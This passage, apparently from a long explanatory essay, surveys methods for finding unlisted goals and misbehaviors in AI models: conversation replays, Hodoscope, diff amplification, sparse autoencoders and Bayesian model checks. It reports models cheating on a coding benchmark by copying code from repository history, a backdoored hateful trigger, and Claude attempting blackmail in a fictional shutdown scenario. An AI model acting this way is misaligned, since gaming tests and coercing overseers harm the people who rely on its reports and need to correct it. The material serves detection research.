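Nobody had listed this pattern. Someone reasoning from the reward, the usual human drives or theories of AI risk would hardly have thought of it, and a test with one user and one question would not have revealed it. Once people had noticed it, they could look for it. Anthropic apparently now tracks it, since *Section 5*, a digest of the company's 2026 assessment of a later model's welfare, mentions a reduction in spiritual behavior.

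### Replaying ordinary use

To forecast calculator hacking and other misbehavior, Williams and colleagues took a random sample of old ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated audit then searched the replies for kinds of misbehavior that weren't on OpenAI's list. The researchers would add any new kind to the list, estimate how often each kind would occur, and compare the estimates with real conversations after the model's release. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

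The evidence that the audit can find something new is thin. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers showed this in retrospect, and for only one fairly common behavior. The evidence for its estimates of misbehavior rates is stronger. In 13 cases where the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction of 12 changes, while OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted 7.

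Replays also don't look like tests. When asked to distinguish tests from real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replays as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and at least 98.9 percent of conventional tests. An agent that hides a goal whenever it suspects a test would therefore have fewer clues that a replay is one.

Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) compares earlier and later moments of the same conversation. Language models look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsens, judge whether ChatGPT did anything to cause it, and group the problems they find into themes. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one such conversation, the model ended eight replies in a row with the same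 offer of further help instead of doing the obvious next step, though any one of these replies would have looked fine on its own.

This method is badly suited to a model whose goal is the user's approval. Such a model would flatter users and avoid giving them bad news, which would tend to improve their mood.

### Comparing groups of agents

A group of agents can also stand out against other groups. *Hodoscope* is the name of a tool and of the paper in which Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) describe it. It takes records of agents at work, sorted into groups, such as different models doing the same tasks or one model doing different tasks. Then:

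1. The tool splits each record into single actions, such as one command.
2. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, what the agent did and why, leaving out details of the particular project.
3. The tool places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.
4. For each group, it calculates where on the map that group's actions are unusually dense, and a person reads actions from those regions.

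If $f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions at point $p$, and there are $K$ groups, the quantity in step 4 is

$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p)$$

Zhong and colleagues applied this method to over 63,000 actions and found a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a programming test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of actions in which it browsed the project's saved history. The original code was still there, and the model was copying it. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

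They also measured how many actions a person would have to read before finding the first confirmed case of cheating, averaged over ten runs:

| Records | With Hodoscope | In random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench (tasks an agent can pass only by cheating) | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | 3 | 29 |

The researchers already knew about the cheating in the last two rows, so they could use it to check the tool. The tool works less well when every group behaves the same way, because the difference in density is then close to zero. For example, if every agent in the comparison had trained in corridors with a lamp above the door, walking to the lamp wouldn't stand out. Very rare behavior also may not form a visible cluster.

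In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a model before and after someone modifies it. They give both versions the same prompts, grouped by subject. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and writes a hypothesis about how the versions differ. Another language model then uses the hypothesis to judge which version wrote each reply to a set of new prompts. Pope and colleagues keep only the hypotheses that pass this test after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The process costs about nine cents per hypothesis.

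In one case, researchers changed ten facts in a small Llama model by adjusting its weights directly. One edit involved Tirana, the capital of Albania. The model then brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in reply to unrelated prompts and often described entertainers as political figures. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as one-word answers had shown almost no change.

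The findings also depended on the prompts. In another case, developers had trained a model to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about personality and values, none of 135 hypotheses passed. With prompts that mostly asked the model to complete statements about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, and those described vaguer and less accurate answers. Someone using only the personality prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

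### Making rare behavior common

A side effect that appears once in 10,000 replies is easy to miss in any of these comparisons. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the effects of training to make such behavior more frequent. A language model derives its next-word probabilities from a score for each word. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, computes the scores before and after the training and uses

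$$\text{amplified} = \text{after} + \alpha\,(\text{after} - \text{before})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose training raised the probability of a word from 0.001 to 0.01 percent and barely changed the others. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified probability is about 0.1 percent, because the formula applies the tenfold increase a second time. The same thing happens at each later word.

Goodfire trained a small model on medical advice, 5 percent of which was bad. The model then gave a harmful answer to an unrelated question about marriage roughly once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to 1 in 30. Another experiment used a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, amplification raised the phrase's frequency from 1 in 5,000 replies to 1 in 50, so an investigator could discover the phrase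 without knowing the trigger. In both experiments the researchers knew what to count. An investigator who didn't know this would have to read the amplified replies and notice that something was odd.

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), working with the research organization Transluce, searched instead for single user messages that lead a model to behave badly or strangely. One method uses access to the model's internals to evolve prompts toward a chosen behavior, and the other generates and tests many prompts. A language model judges each reply against a written definition of the behavior. The researchers then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled more replies to estimate how often each pattern produces the behavior.

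The resulting catalog has over 1,300 patterns and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Some patterns are dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, and others are odd. For example, one model made up a name for the user, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. Some behaviors appeared in 1 percent of replies and others in nearly all of them. Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian or why some of the dangerous patterns occur.

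### Where expectations come back in

All of these methods rely on some prior ideas. WeirdChat looked for particular kinds of trouble: harm to users, inappropriate or illicit behavior, models misrepresenting their own actions, harmful or illegal advice, and misinformation. A model that steered every conversation toward lamps would fit none of these categories. The Russian answer doesn't obviously fit them either, so the search does find some things outside its categories, though it wasn't designed to.

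The judge's written definition, or rubric, can also be wrong. An early rubric for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin. Automated searches tend to exploit such errors, so people reviewed what the search had found, and a language model revised the rubric until the judge agreed with them. This removes false alarms, but it also makes the judge more like its reviewers. A judge may also miss a behavior that nobody has described to it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading a project's history to find the answer, the model called this "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after reading a report about it.

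Describing more behaviors to a judge doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues gave judges six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope. Weaker judges got better at detecting cheating, but the strongest judge's detection rate fell from 86 percent to 58 percent at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus too narrowly on those particular tricks.

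Labels bring in expectations even when nobody is looking for harm. Hodoscope's summaries include a motive, which a language model guesses in about ten words beginning with "For". Every action therefore gets a hypothesis about the agent's purpose before a person sees it, and actions with similar guesses end up close together on the map. If an agent were attracted to a mixture of brightness and texture that has no name, the model would probably guess "For inspecting the lamp". Reviewers can still read the original record, but they may not think to question the summary. Kwon and Zou discarded 9,682 texts, 3.8 percent of their collection, that their labeling model had marked "unknown" or "failed". Most were probably meaningless, but they could have included a pattern without a name.

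### From a pattern to a goal

A hypothesis about an agent's goal has to predict what the agent will do in untested situations, as well as describe the pattern in what it has already done. *Toward a public science of model behavior* makes the related point that the behavior a researcher chooses to measure in a test usually stands in for a more general tendency. Several goals could usually explain the same pattern, so finding a pattern completes only the first step of strong inference, which is coming up with hypotheses.

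MiniMax-M2.5 might have copied the old code because it wanted to pass the tests with as little work as possible, or because it wanted to restore the project to its original state. Or it might just have a habit of reading a project's history first. Removing the history can't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict that the copying would stop. Investigators could leave the history in place and plant an error in the old code that makes it fail the tests. An agent that wanted to pass would repair the copy or give up on it, while one that wanted to restore the original would submit it unchanged. A habit of reading the history should show up even in tasks where the history is useless.

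The spiritual conversations could also have more than one explanation. Claude may want to reach that state and steer toward it, or each copy may agree warmly with the other's last message and go slightly further, so that they end up there without either having aimed at it. Claude's descriptions of the state as joyful wouldn't settle this, because it might say the same about many other states if a conversation led there. A better test would pair Claude with a partner that stays friendly but keeps returning to gardening. Claude should keep trying to bring the conversation back to spiritual topics if it wants the state, and settle into talking about gardening if the cause is mutual agreement.

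Once investigators have stated a candidate goal, they can test it with a tool such as *Bloom*, which takes a behavior specified by a researcher, generates many situations, and measures how often the behavior occurs and how severe it is. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), who present *Bloom*, published results for four behaviors in 16 models. They contrast it with open-ended auditing, which doesn't start from a specified behavior, and investigators need both kinds of tool.

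### How much remains unseen

After reading many transcripts, investigators would like to know how likely the next one is to show something new. The Good-Turing rule of thumb gives an estimate here, as it did for Davidson and colleagues' game structures. Suppose investigators read 1,000 transcripts drawn at random, each of which shows one pattern, and 40 patterns appear exactly once. The chance that the next transcript shows a new pattern is then about

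$$\frac{40}{1000} = 4 \text{ percent}$$

To see why, pretend that one of the 1,000 transcripts arrived last. It would have shown something new only if its pattern appears in none of the other 999, and that is true of 40 of them. More exactly, let $p_i$ be the probability that a random transcript shows pattern $i$. After $N$ transcripts, the expected chance of a new pattern is the left side below, and the expected share of one-off patterns is the right side:

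$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N} \;\approx\; \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The two sums differ only by one factor of $1-p_i$ in each term. That factor is close to 1 for rare patterns, and common patterns contribute almost nothing to either sum.

Investigators can't tell from the 4 percent probability whether a few hundred or a few thousand patterns remain undiscovered. If there were 400 rare patterns that each occurred once in 10,000 transcripts on average, they would expect to see about 36 of them exactly once in 1,000 transcripts. If there were 4,000 that each occurred once in 100,000, they would expect to see about 40 exactly once. They also can't tell whether any of the undiscovered patterns is dangerous.

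The estimate also holds only for more transcripts of the same kind. Investigators could apply it to the replays of Williams and colleagues, who sampled conversations uniformly. But the sample excluded conversations with attached files and all use of OpenAI's coding agent, so the estimate wouldn't cover patterns that appear only in those excluded uses.

The formula fails for targeted search, because the counts then depend on how the search works. Suppose a search like WeirdChat's keeps returning to the same five patterns and produces 200 transcripts of each. No pattern appears exactly once, so the formula gives a zero chance of finding anything new. If the researchers program the search to avoid repeats, it might produce 1,000 patterns once each, and the formula would give 100 percent, even though the model could be the same in both cases. Anthropic has trained a program to propose categories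 of user questions, rewarding it for categories in which a model violates its intended character. As the program learns, its questions become less like a random sample.

Amplification similarly distorts the counts, as Goodfire notes, by making behaviors look more frequent than they are. At the amplified rate of 1 in 30, a behavior that normally occurs once in 10,000 replies would appear about 33 times in 1,000 and no longer count as rare. Investigators could correct for this if they knew how much more likely the method had made each transcript. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for rare failures, sampling risky conversations more heavily and then adjusting for the oversampling. A search that evolves its prompts usually doesn't provide the numbers needed for this adjustment.

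Even with random sampling, the estimate counts only patterns that the labels can distinguish. Suppose the corridor investigators label each of their 20 trials "went left" or "went right". Each label occurs many times, so the estimated chance that the next trial will show something new is zero, although neither label records that the agent walked to the lamp every time.

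## Finding candidates inside the network

Investigators could search an agent's network for activity that tracks something in the corridor and then find out what it is, rather than choosing labels for the agent's behavior in advance.

For every input, each layer of a network computes a list of numbers called activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns of increases and decreases across many of the numbers. A direction that tends to respond to one recognizable kind of input is called a feature. The chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero were also directions, but researchers had to choose chess positions to compare in order to find them. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone choosing examples to compare.

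### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to copy the activations of the first. It converts the list of activations, $x$, into a list $z$ that is usually longer but consists mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds $x$ from $z$. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives the simplest form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

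ReLU changes negative numbers to zero. Each column of the table $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in $z$ is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the tables $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the copying error. The second is a penalty, the sum of the numbers in $z$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and makes the copy worse. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the penalty is used because a large collection of text covers many concepts, but any one sentence involves only a few.

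The features come without names, so a language model usually labels each one by comparing texts that strongly activate it with texts that don't, and describing what the first group has in common. Researchers can check the label by having a language model mark new texts for that concept and measuring how well the marks match the feature's activity.

### From a changed feature to a candidate goal

Suppose the corridor agent's network first learned to recognize objects and then learned to earn the reward. Investigators who have both versions could proceed as follows:

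1. Run both versions on the same inputs and rank the features by how much their average activity rose.
2. Read the inputs that most activate the top features. One feature might respond to views with a lamp at the left end.
3. State a candidate goal, "go to the lamp".
4. Predict what will happen if they strengthen or suppress the feature, then do it. Researchers call this steering. In a corridor with no lamp and the door at the right, strengthening "lamp at the left end" should send a lamp-seeker left, while an agent that wants the door should still go right.

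Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a similar procedure at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Other researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. After training on the bad car advice, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank.

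The researchers used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features. On 44 prompts that tend to elicit misbehavior, they compared each feature's activity before and after the training, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misbehavior while leaving the answers mostly coherent. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehavior in the models trained on bad advice. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm.

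Somebody reading the training data would have listed "give bad car advice". The features suggested something broader, like "play the villain", which also covers the bank robbery. The toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the models still scored zero for misbehavior on the 44 prompts.

The 44 prompts, however, existed because people already knew about the misbehavior. Wang and colleagues repeated the first step without those prompts, measuring the features on the training examples instead. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most, so someone patiently going through the list might have found them. But the next step is to pick out the features that cause misbehavior, and the researchers don't know how to do that without knowing which misbehavior to measure. They also describe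 their case as fairly easy, since the training was short and narrow and its effect was obvious.

Later work has made both steps of the procedure more rigorous. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a model trained on harmless examples from the same subject, to cancel out features that rise only because of the subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that steering tests need random directions as a control. Pushing a network's activity far enough in almost any direction may change what it does.

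### Cheese in the maze agent

The first work to locate a goal inside a trained agent did not use an autoencoder. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese near the upper right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner, the agent reached the cheese 71 percent of the time, so "go to the corner" was not its only goal. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the split, predicted with 82 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71 percent for always guessing that it would.

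About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 grids that correspond roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers looked at these grids and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced those 11 with the corresponding grids from another maze. The agent's most probable move at the point of separation changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

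They could also redirect the agent by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze, where there was no cheese, but it ignored some locations. To measure this, they averaged the probability of each step on the direct path to the chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

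This is good evidence that the agent pursues cheese, but weaker evidence that the method can discover goals, because the researchers already knew about the cheese and looked for activity that followed it.

### Reading what training left behind

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to identify what a model had learned without being told. They studied 33 language models that had received extra training on something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes, risky financial advice or a secret word to keep. They ran each model, before and after this training, on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. They then interpreted the difference in two ways:

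- They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name whatever the inserted activity stands for. For the financial model, the top words included "stocks" and "investments".
- They added it to the model's activity while the model answered ordinary requests. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the financial model wrote about doubling returns.

They gave these results to an AI agent built on GPT-5, which could try five prompts on each model and proposed what the model had learned. It got at least the broad subject right for 91 percent of the models. An agent that could try 50 prompts but didn't have the results did so for 39 percent.

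These numbers are probably too optimistic for models that developers release. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. When the researchers mixed equal amounts of ordinary text into the narrow training, the agent mostly failed. They suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a network does slightly better by representing cakes in its activity all the time. So if developers plant a goal in a model by narrow training to measure how often colleagues can find it, their estimate may be much too high.

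### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's Jacobian lens doesn't need an earlier version of the model for comparison. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a way to list the words that a network's activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. They measure how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final layer at the same or a later position $t'$, and average over 1,000 prompts:

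$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's own last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, a high-scoring word is one the activation tends to produce in many contexts, not just the next word in this one. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had picked a sport without naming it, "soccer" scored high. Swapping the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made the model answer "rugby".

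The lens can suggest candidate goals that a model doesn't mention. Researchers had trained one model to appease the biases of reward models. On ordinary prompts, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its activity. Someone who had never considered "please the reward model" as a goal could have added it to the list of candidates after seeing those words.

However, the part of a model's activity that the lens can put into words never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation. It covers only concepts that match a single vocabulary item, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practiced misbehavior might run without passing through it. A habit like the goblins, or a goal that training had made automatic, could be in the rest of the activity.

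### Discovery and its rivals

Sparse autoencoders lost some of their reputation in 2025. At DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features could detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks that weren't in the training examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations, was almost perfect. A classifier using a single feature couldn't fit its training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Probes trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse, which suggests that copying loses relevant information. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a broader move toward methods whose usefulness can be shown on measurable tasks.

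Peng and colleagues answer that these tests start from a known concept. Researchers can collect examples and train a probe for a concept they can already name, such as "harmful request", but not for one they haven't thought of. Peng and colleagues think autoencoders are most useful for finding these unknown concepts. In one of their examples, researchers used autoencoder features to find out what makes people click on news headlines, and got more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did. They add that an unreliable feature does little harm here, because researchers can check the hypothesis directly once they have it in words.

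This argument applies well to listing candidate goals. An investigator needs the feature only to think of the lamp, and can then test the lamp in the corridor. But the test catches only wrong candidates. If the autoencoder has no feature for the agent's goal, as DeepMind's apparently had none for harmful intent, that goal won't be on the list.

Simpler methods may also find the same things. The DeepMind team used features to discover accidental differences in its data, such as prompts that ended in brackets, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports similar results with simple methods. Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the persona selection model, acknowledged in a discussion of DeepMind's post that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in his own team's auditing exercise. Such a search is a serious alternative when investigators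 have the training data, but it doesn't help with a goal that the data doesn't make obvious. The case for looking inside the network is stronger for those goals, though nobody has yet shown that it works on a goal that was truly unknown.

### What the features leave out

The penalty in the loss function can distort the features. Suppose the network has one direction for "bright" and another at right angles to it for "lamp", and every lamp is bright, so a lamp produces one unit of activity along each. An autoencoder with these two features would use both to represent a lamp, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. An autoencoder with one feature for "bright" and another halfway between the two directions could reproduce the same activity with the second feature alone. That feature's activity would be $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$. Both autoencoders reproduce the activity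 equally well, so training favors the second, whose "bright" feature stays inactive for lamps. Researchers call this feature absorption. If the agent were following brightness, investigators might see only a "lamp" feature and list the wrong goal.

The result can also depend on the training run. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose which found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Investigators could train several and pool the candidates, which is an easy way to make the list less likely to miss one, though it gives them more features to read.

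Labels reintroduce human vocabulary. The "unknown" concepts that Peng and colleagues have in mind are often familiar ones, such as surprise in a headline, that the researcher didn't know were relevant. The lamp is unknown in this sense. The autoencoder might well have a feature for the nameless mixture of brightness and texture, but a language model would probably label it "lamp".

### Representing a thing and wanting it

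An agent has to represent many things it doesn't want. The maze agent needs to know where the walls are, so a feature for walls would always be active and would affect where it goes. Wang and colleagues' steering tests are stronger evidence than activity alone, but strengthening a feature can create a behavior that wasn't there. When Anthropic strengthened a chatbot's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the chatbot brought the bridge into nearly every answer, but that doesn't mean the original model wanted to talk about it. Suppressing a feature is more informative because it shows whether the agent was relying on it.

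Even then, the agent may have been using the feature only to detect the cheese. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the activity that cheese adds to the network, the agent sought cheese much less, often as if it couldn't perceive it. Adding the same activity a second time did not make the agent seek cheese more. This is what we would expect if the activity encodes where the cheese is and something else determines how strongly the agent pursues it.

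Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read fictional emails in which an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down. Before the model replied, the lens listed words such as "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Anyone reading those emails would think of blackmail, whether or not they wanted to commit it. The lens also listed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The first set of words was therefore worth following up, but the researchers needed an experiment to find out what the model would do.

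Suppose suppressing the "lamp" feature stops the agent in the corridor from going to the lamp. The agent may want the lamp, or it may have learned to use the lamp as a landmark for finding the door. In either case, it would also follow an imaginary lamp to the left end. To tell these apart, the investigators could put the real lamp at one end and the door at the other, and hide the door until the agent reached the lamp. An agent that was using the lamp as a landmark should then turn around and go to the door, while one that wanted the lamp should stay.

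## Detecting that the true goal is missing from the list

Any of these sources can fail to supply the true goal, so investigators need a way to notice when it is missing. Bayes' rule doesn't provide one, because it only compares the listed candidates with each other. Statisticians separately check whether any listed hypothesis fits the data in absolute terms, a step called model criticism. George Box was an early advocate, and Gelman and Shalizi (2010) build on his work in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They point out that Bayesian software works as if one of the listed hypotheses were exactly true. The scientist using it knows not to assume this, and so has to check the result by other means.

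### The posterior predictive check

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted hypotheses. In the corridor, it has four steps:

1. Start from the posterior after the 20 trials, which is 98.8 percent for "reach the door" and 1.2 percent for "go right".
2. Choose a number $T$ that summarizes the data and would reveal an important misfit. Here $T$ is the number of trials in which the agent went to the door's side.
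3. Pick one of the two goals at random according to the posterior. Simulate an agent with that goal and 10 percent errors in the same 20 trials, and record its $T$. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the share of simulated agents whose $T$ is as low as the real one, which was 11.

As before, an agent that wants the door should score about 18. It scores 11 or less only if it makes at least 9 errors, which happens in about one experiment in 17,000:

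$$\sum_{k=9}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.00006$$

The result depends on the choice of $T$, though. About 1.2 percent of the simulated agents want to go right. They end up on the door's side about half the time, so 88 percent of them score 11 or less, which raises the overall share to about 1 percent and makes the misfit look much less serious. A better $T$ is the number of trials matched by whichever goal matches more of them. The real agent also scores 11 on this measure, but a simulated agent with either goal scores that low with a probability of at most 0.00006, so both listed goals fail.

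Gelman and Shalizi stress that posterior predictive checks let scientists reject a hypothesis without having a better one. Early in the twentieth century, physicists knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Statisticians disagree about whether the checks are sensitive enough, but they don't dispute this advantage.

A list that includes the true goal can still fail a check if the assumed error rate is slightly off. Suppose an agent that wants the door makes errors 12 percent of the time instead of the assumed 10. In 10,000 trials, it would reach the door's side about 8,800 times instead of 9,000, which is nearly seven standard deviations too few. Gelman and Shalizi therefore recommend looking at how a model fails. In their research on American voters, they first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. After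 graphs showed that this didn't fit, they let the effect vary and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

The corridor investigators could look at their nine misses in the same way. Random errors should have no pattern. But if the investigators compared the misses with the notes on the lamp, they would see that the lamp was at the opposite end from the door in all nine, and on the door's side in all 11 other trials.

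### How an error rate can hide a misfit

The check worked because the investigators had fixed the error rate at 10 percent. If they had estimated it from the data, the best-fitting value for "reach the door" would have been 9/20, or 45 percent. An agent with that error rate goes to the door's side 11 times out of 20 on average, and 11 times or fewer with a probability of 59 percent, so "reach the door" would have passed easily.

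It also predicts almost nothing. The probability it gives to the 20 choices is $0.55^{11} \times 0.45^{9}$, or about $1.05 \times 10^{-6}$, only 1.1 times the probability from tossing a coin. ("Episode is short", the favorite of the goal grammar, would pass for the same reason.)

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this problem. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and accounts for all the agent's mistakes. For any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed behavior. Watching the agent in more environments therefore doesn't help identify its reward.

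Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. In the corridor, these would include:

- The agent wants nothing and just does what it does.
- At every moment, the agent wants to make exactly the move it makes.
- The agent wants the opposite of every move it makes, and always chooses the worst option.

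They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner leaves an explanation's complexity about the same. "The agent wants the lamp and is good at getting it" is therefore about as simple as "the agent hates the lamp and is as bad as possible at avoiding it". They conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with informal arguments about human psychology. They conclude that inferring goals requires assumptions about rationality that behavior alone can't supply.

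For a trained agent, investigators have some basis for such assumptions. The corridor agent never missed the door in training, so a sudden error rate of 45 percent would need an explanation. Investigators can also measure random errors by repeating one trial, which helps to tell an unlisted goal from random movement. An agent that made random errors 45 percent of the time would go the same way in at least 27 of 30 identical trials in only about one experiment in 24,000. But repetition can't rule out systematic mistakes, because an agent that wants the door but mistakes the lamp for it would walk to the lamp just as reliably as one that wants the lamp.

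According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that assuming the wrong model of how an agent acts on its goals almost always leads to the wrong reward. The 2025 paper's method instead learns the connection between behavior and reward from data. Investigators could try this with agents whose goals they had planted. But for some kinds of behavior, the method's guarantee holds only if the example agents make mistakes in the same way as the agent under study.

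### Low reliability as a warning

A fitted error rate can also reveal a missing goal if investigators pay attention to its value. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, did this for robots that learn what people want from watching them. Their robot estimates two things together: the person's goal $\theta$, and a number $\beta$ for how reliably the person seems to pursue it. The probability of a movement $x$ is proportional to

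$$e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(x)}$$

where $C_\theta(x)$ is how badly the movement serves the goal. When $\beta$ is 0, the person seems to move at random, and when it is large, the person seems nearly perfect. If the most probable $\beta$ is below some threshold for every goal on the list, the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

For a choice between two ends of a corridor, if reaching the goal is worth 1 and missing it 0, a $\beta$ of 2.2 means 10 percent errors, 0.85 means 30 percent and 0 means 50 percent. If the investigators give equal priors to all six combinations of goal and error rate, the 20 trials produce these posteriors:

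| Error rate | "Reach the door" | "Go right" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.0002 percent |
| 30 percent | 16.4 percent | 3.0 percent |
| 50 percent | 40.3 percent | 40.3 percent |

More than 80 percent of the probability is on an error rate of 50 percent, so neither goal explains the behavior. If the agent had gone to the door's side 18 times and to the right 10 times, "reach the door" with a 10 percent error rate would have received 91 percent of the probability.

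Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three aims: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from a laptop. When the researchers told people to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ for the correct aim. When they told people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't on the robot's list, $\beta$ was low for every aim.

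The method sometimes accepted a wrong goal and sometimes doubted a correct one. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that they cared about the laptop. In another test, the goal was to keep the cup close to the table, which was on the list. By the robot's measure, the best movement was to lower the cup straight to the table and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked unreliable, and the robot identified the goal only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

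A more fundamental limitation, according to Bobu and colleagues, is that the robot can mistake a goal missing from its list for slight noise in a person's movements. They expect this to happen more often with longer lists, which are more likely to include something that roughly fits. So adding candidates makes the list more likely to contain the true goal, but makes it harder to notice when the goal is missing.

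The value of $\beta$ is meaningful only if the size of the reward is fixed. An agent that values the door at 2 and has a $\beta$ of 1 behaves exactly like one that values it at 1 and has a $\beta$ of 2. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to show that misjudging an agent's error rate amounts to rescaling its reward, and that the resulting harm grows with the square of the mismatch, so small misjudgments do little harm. Other recent work, such as *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), still assumes that the true reward is in the class of rewards under consideration.

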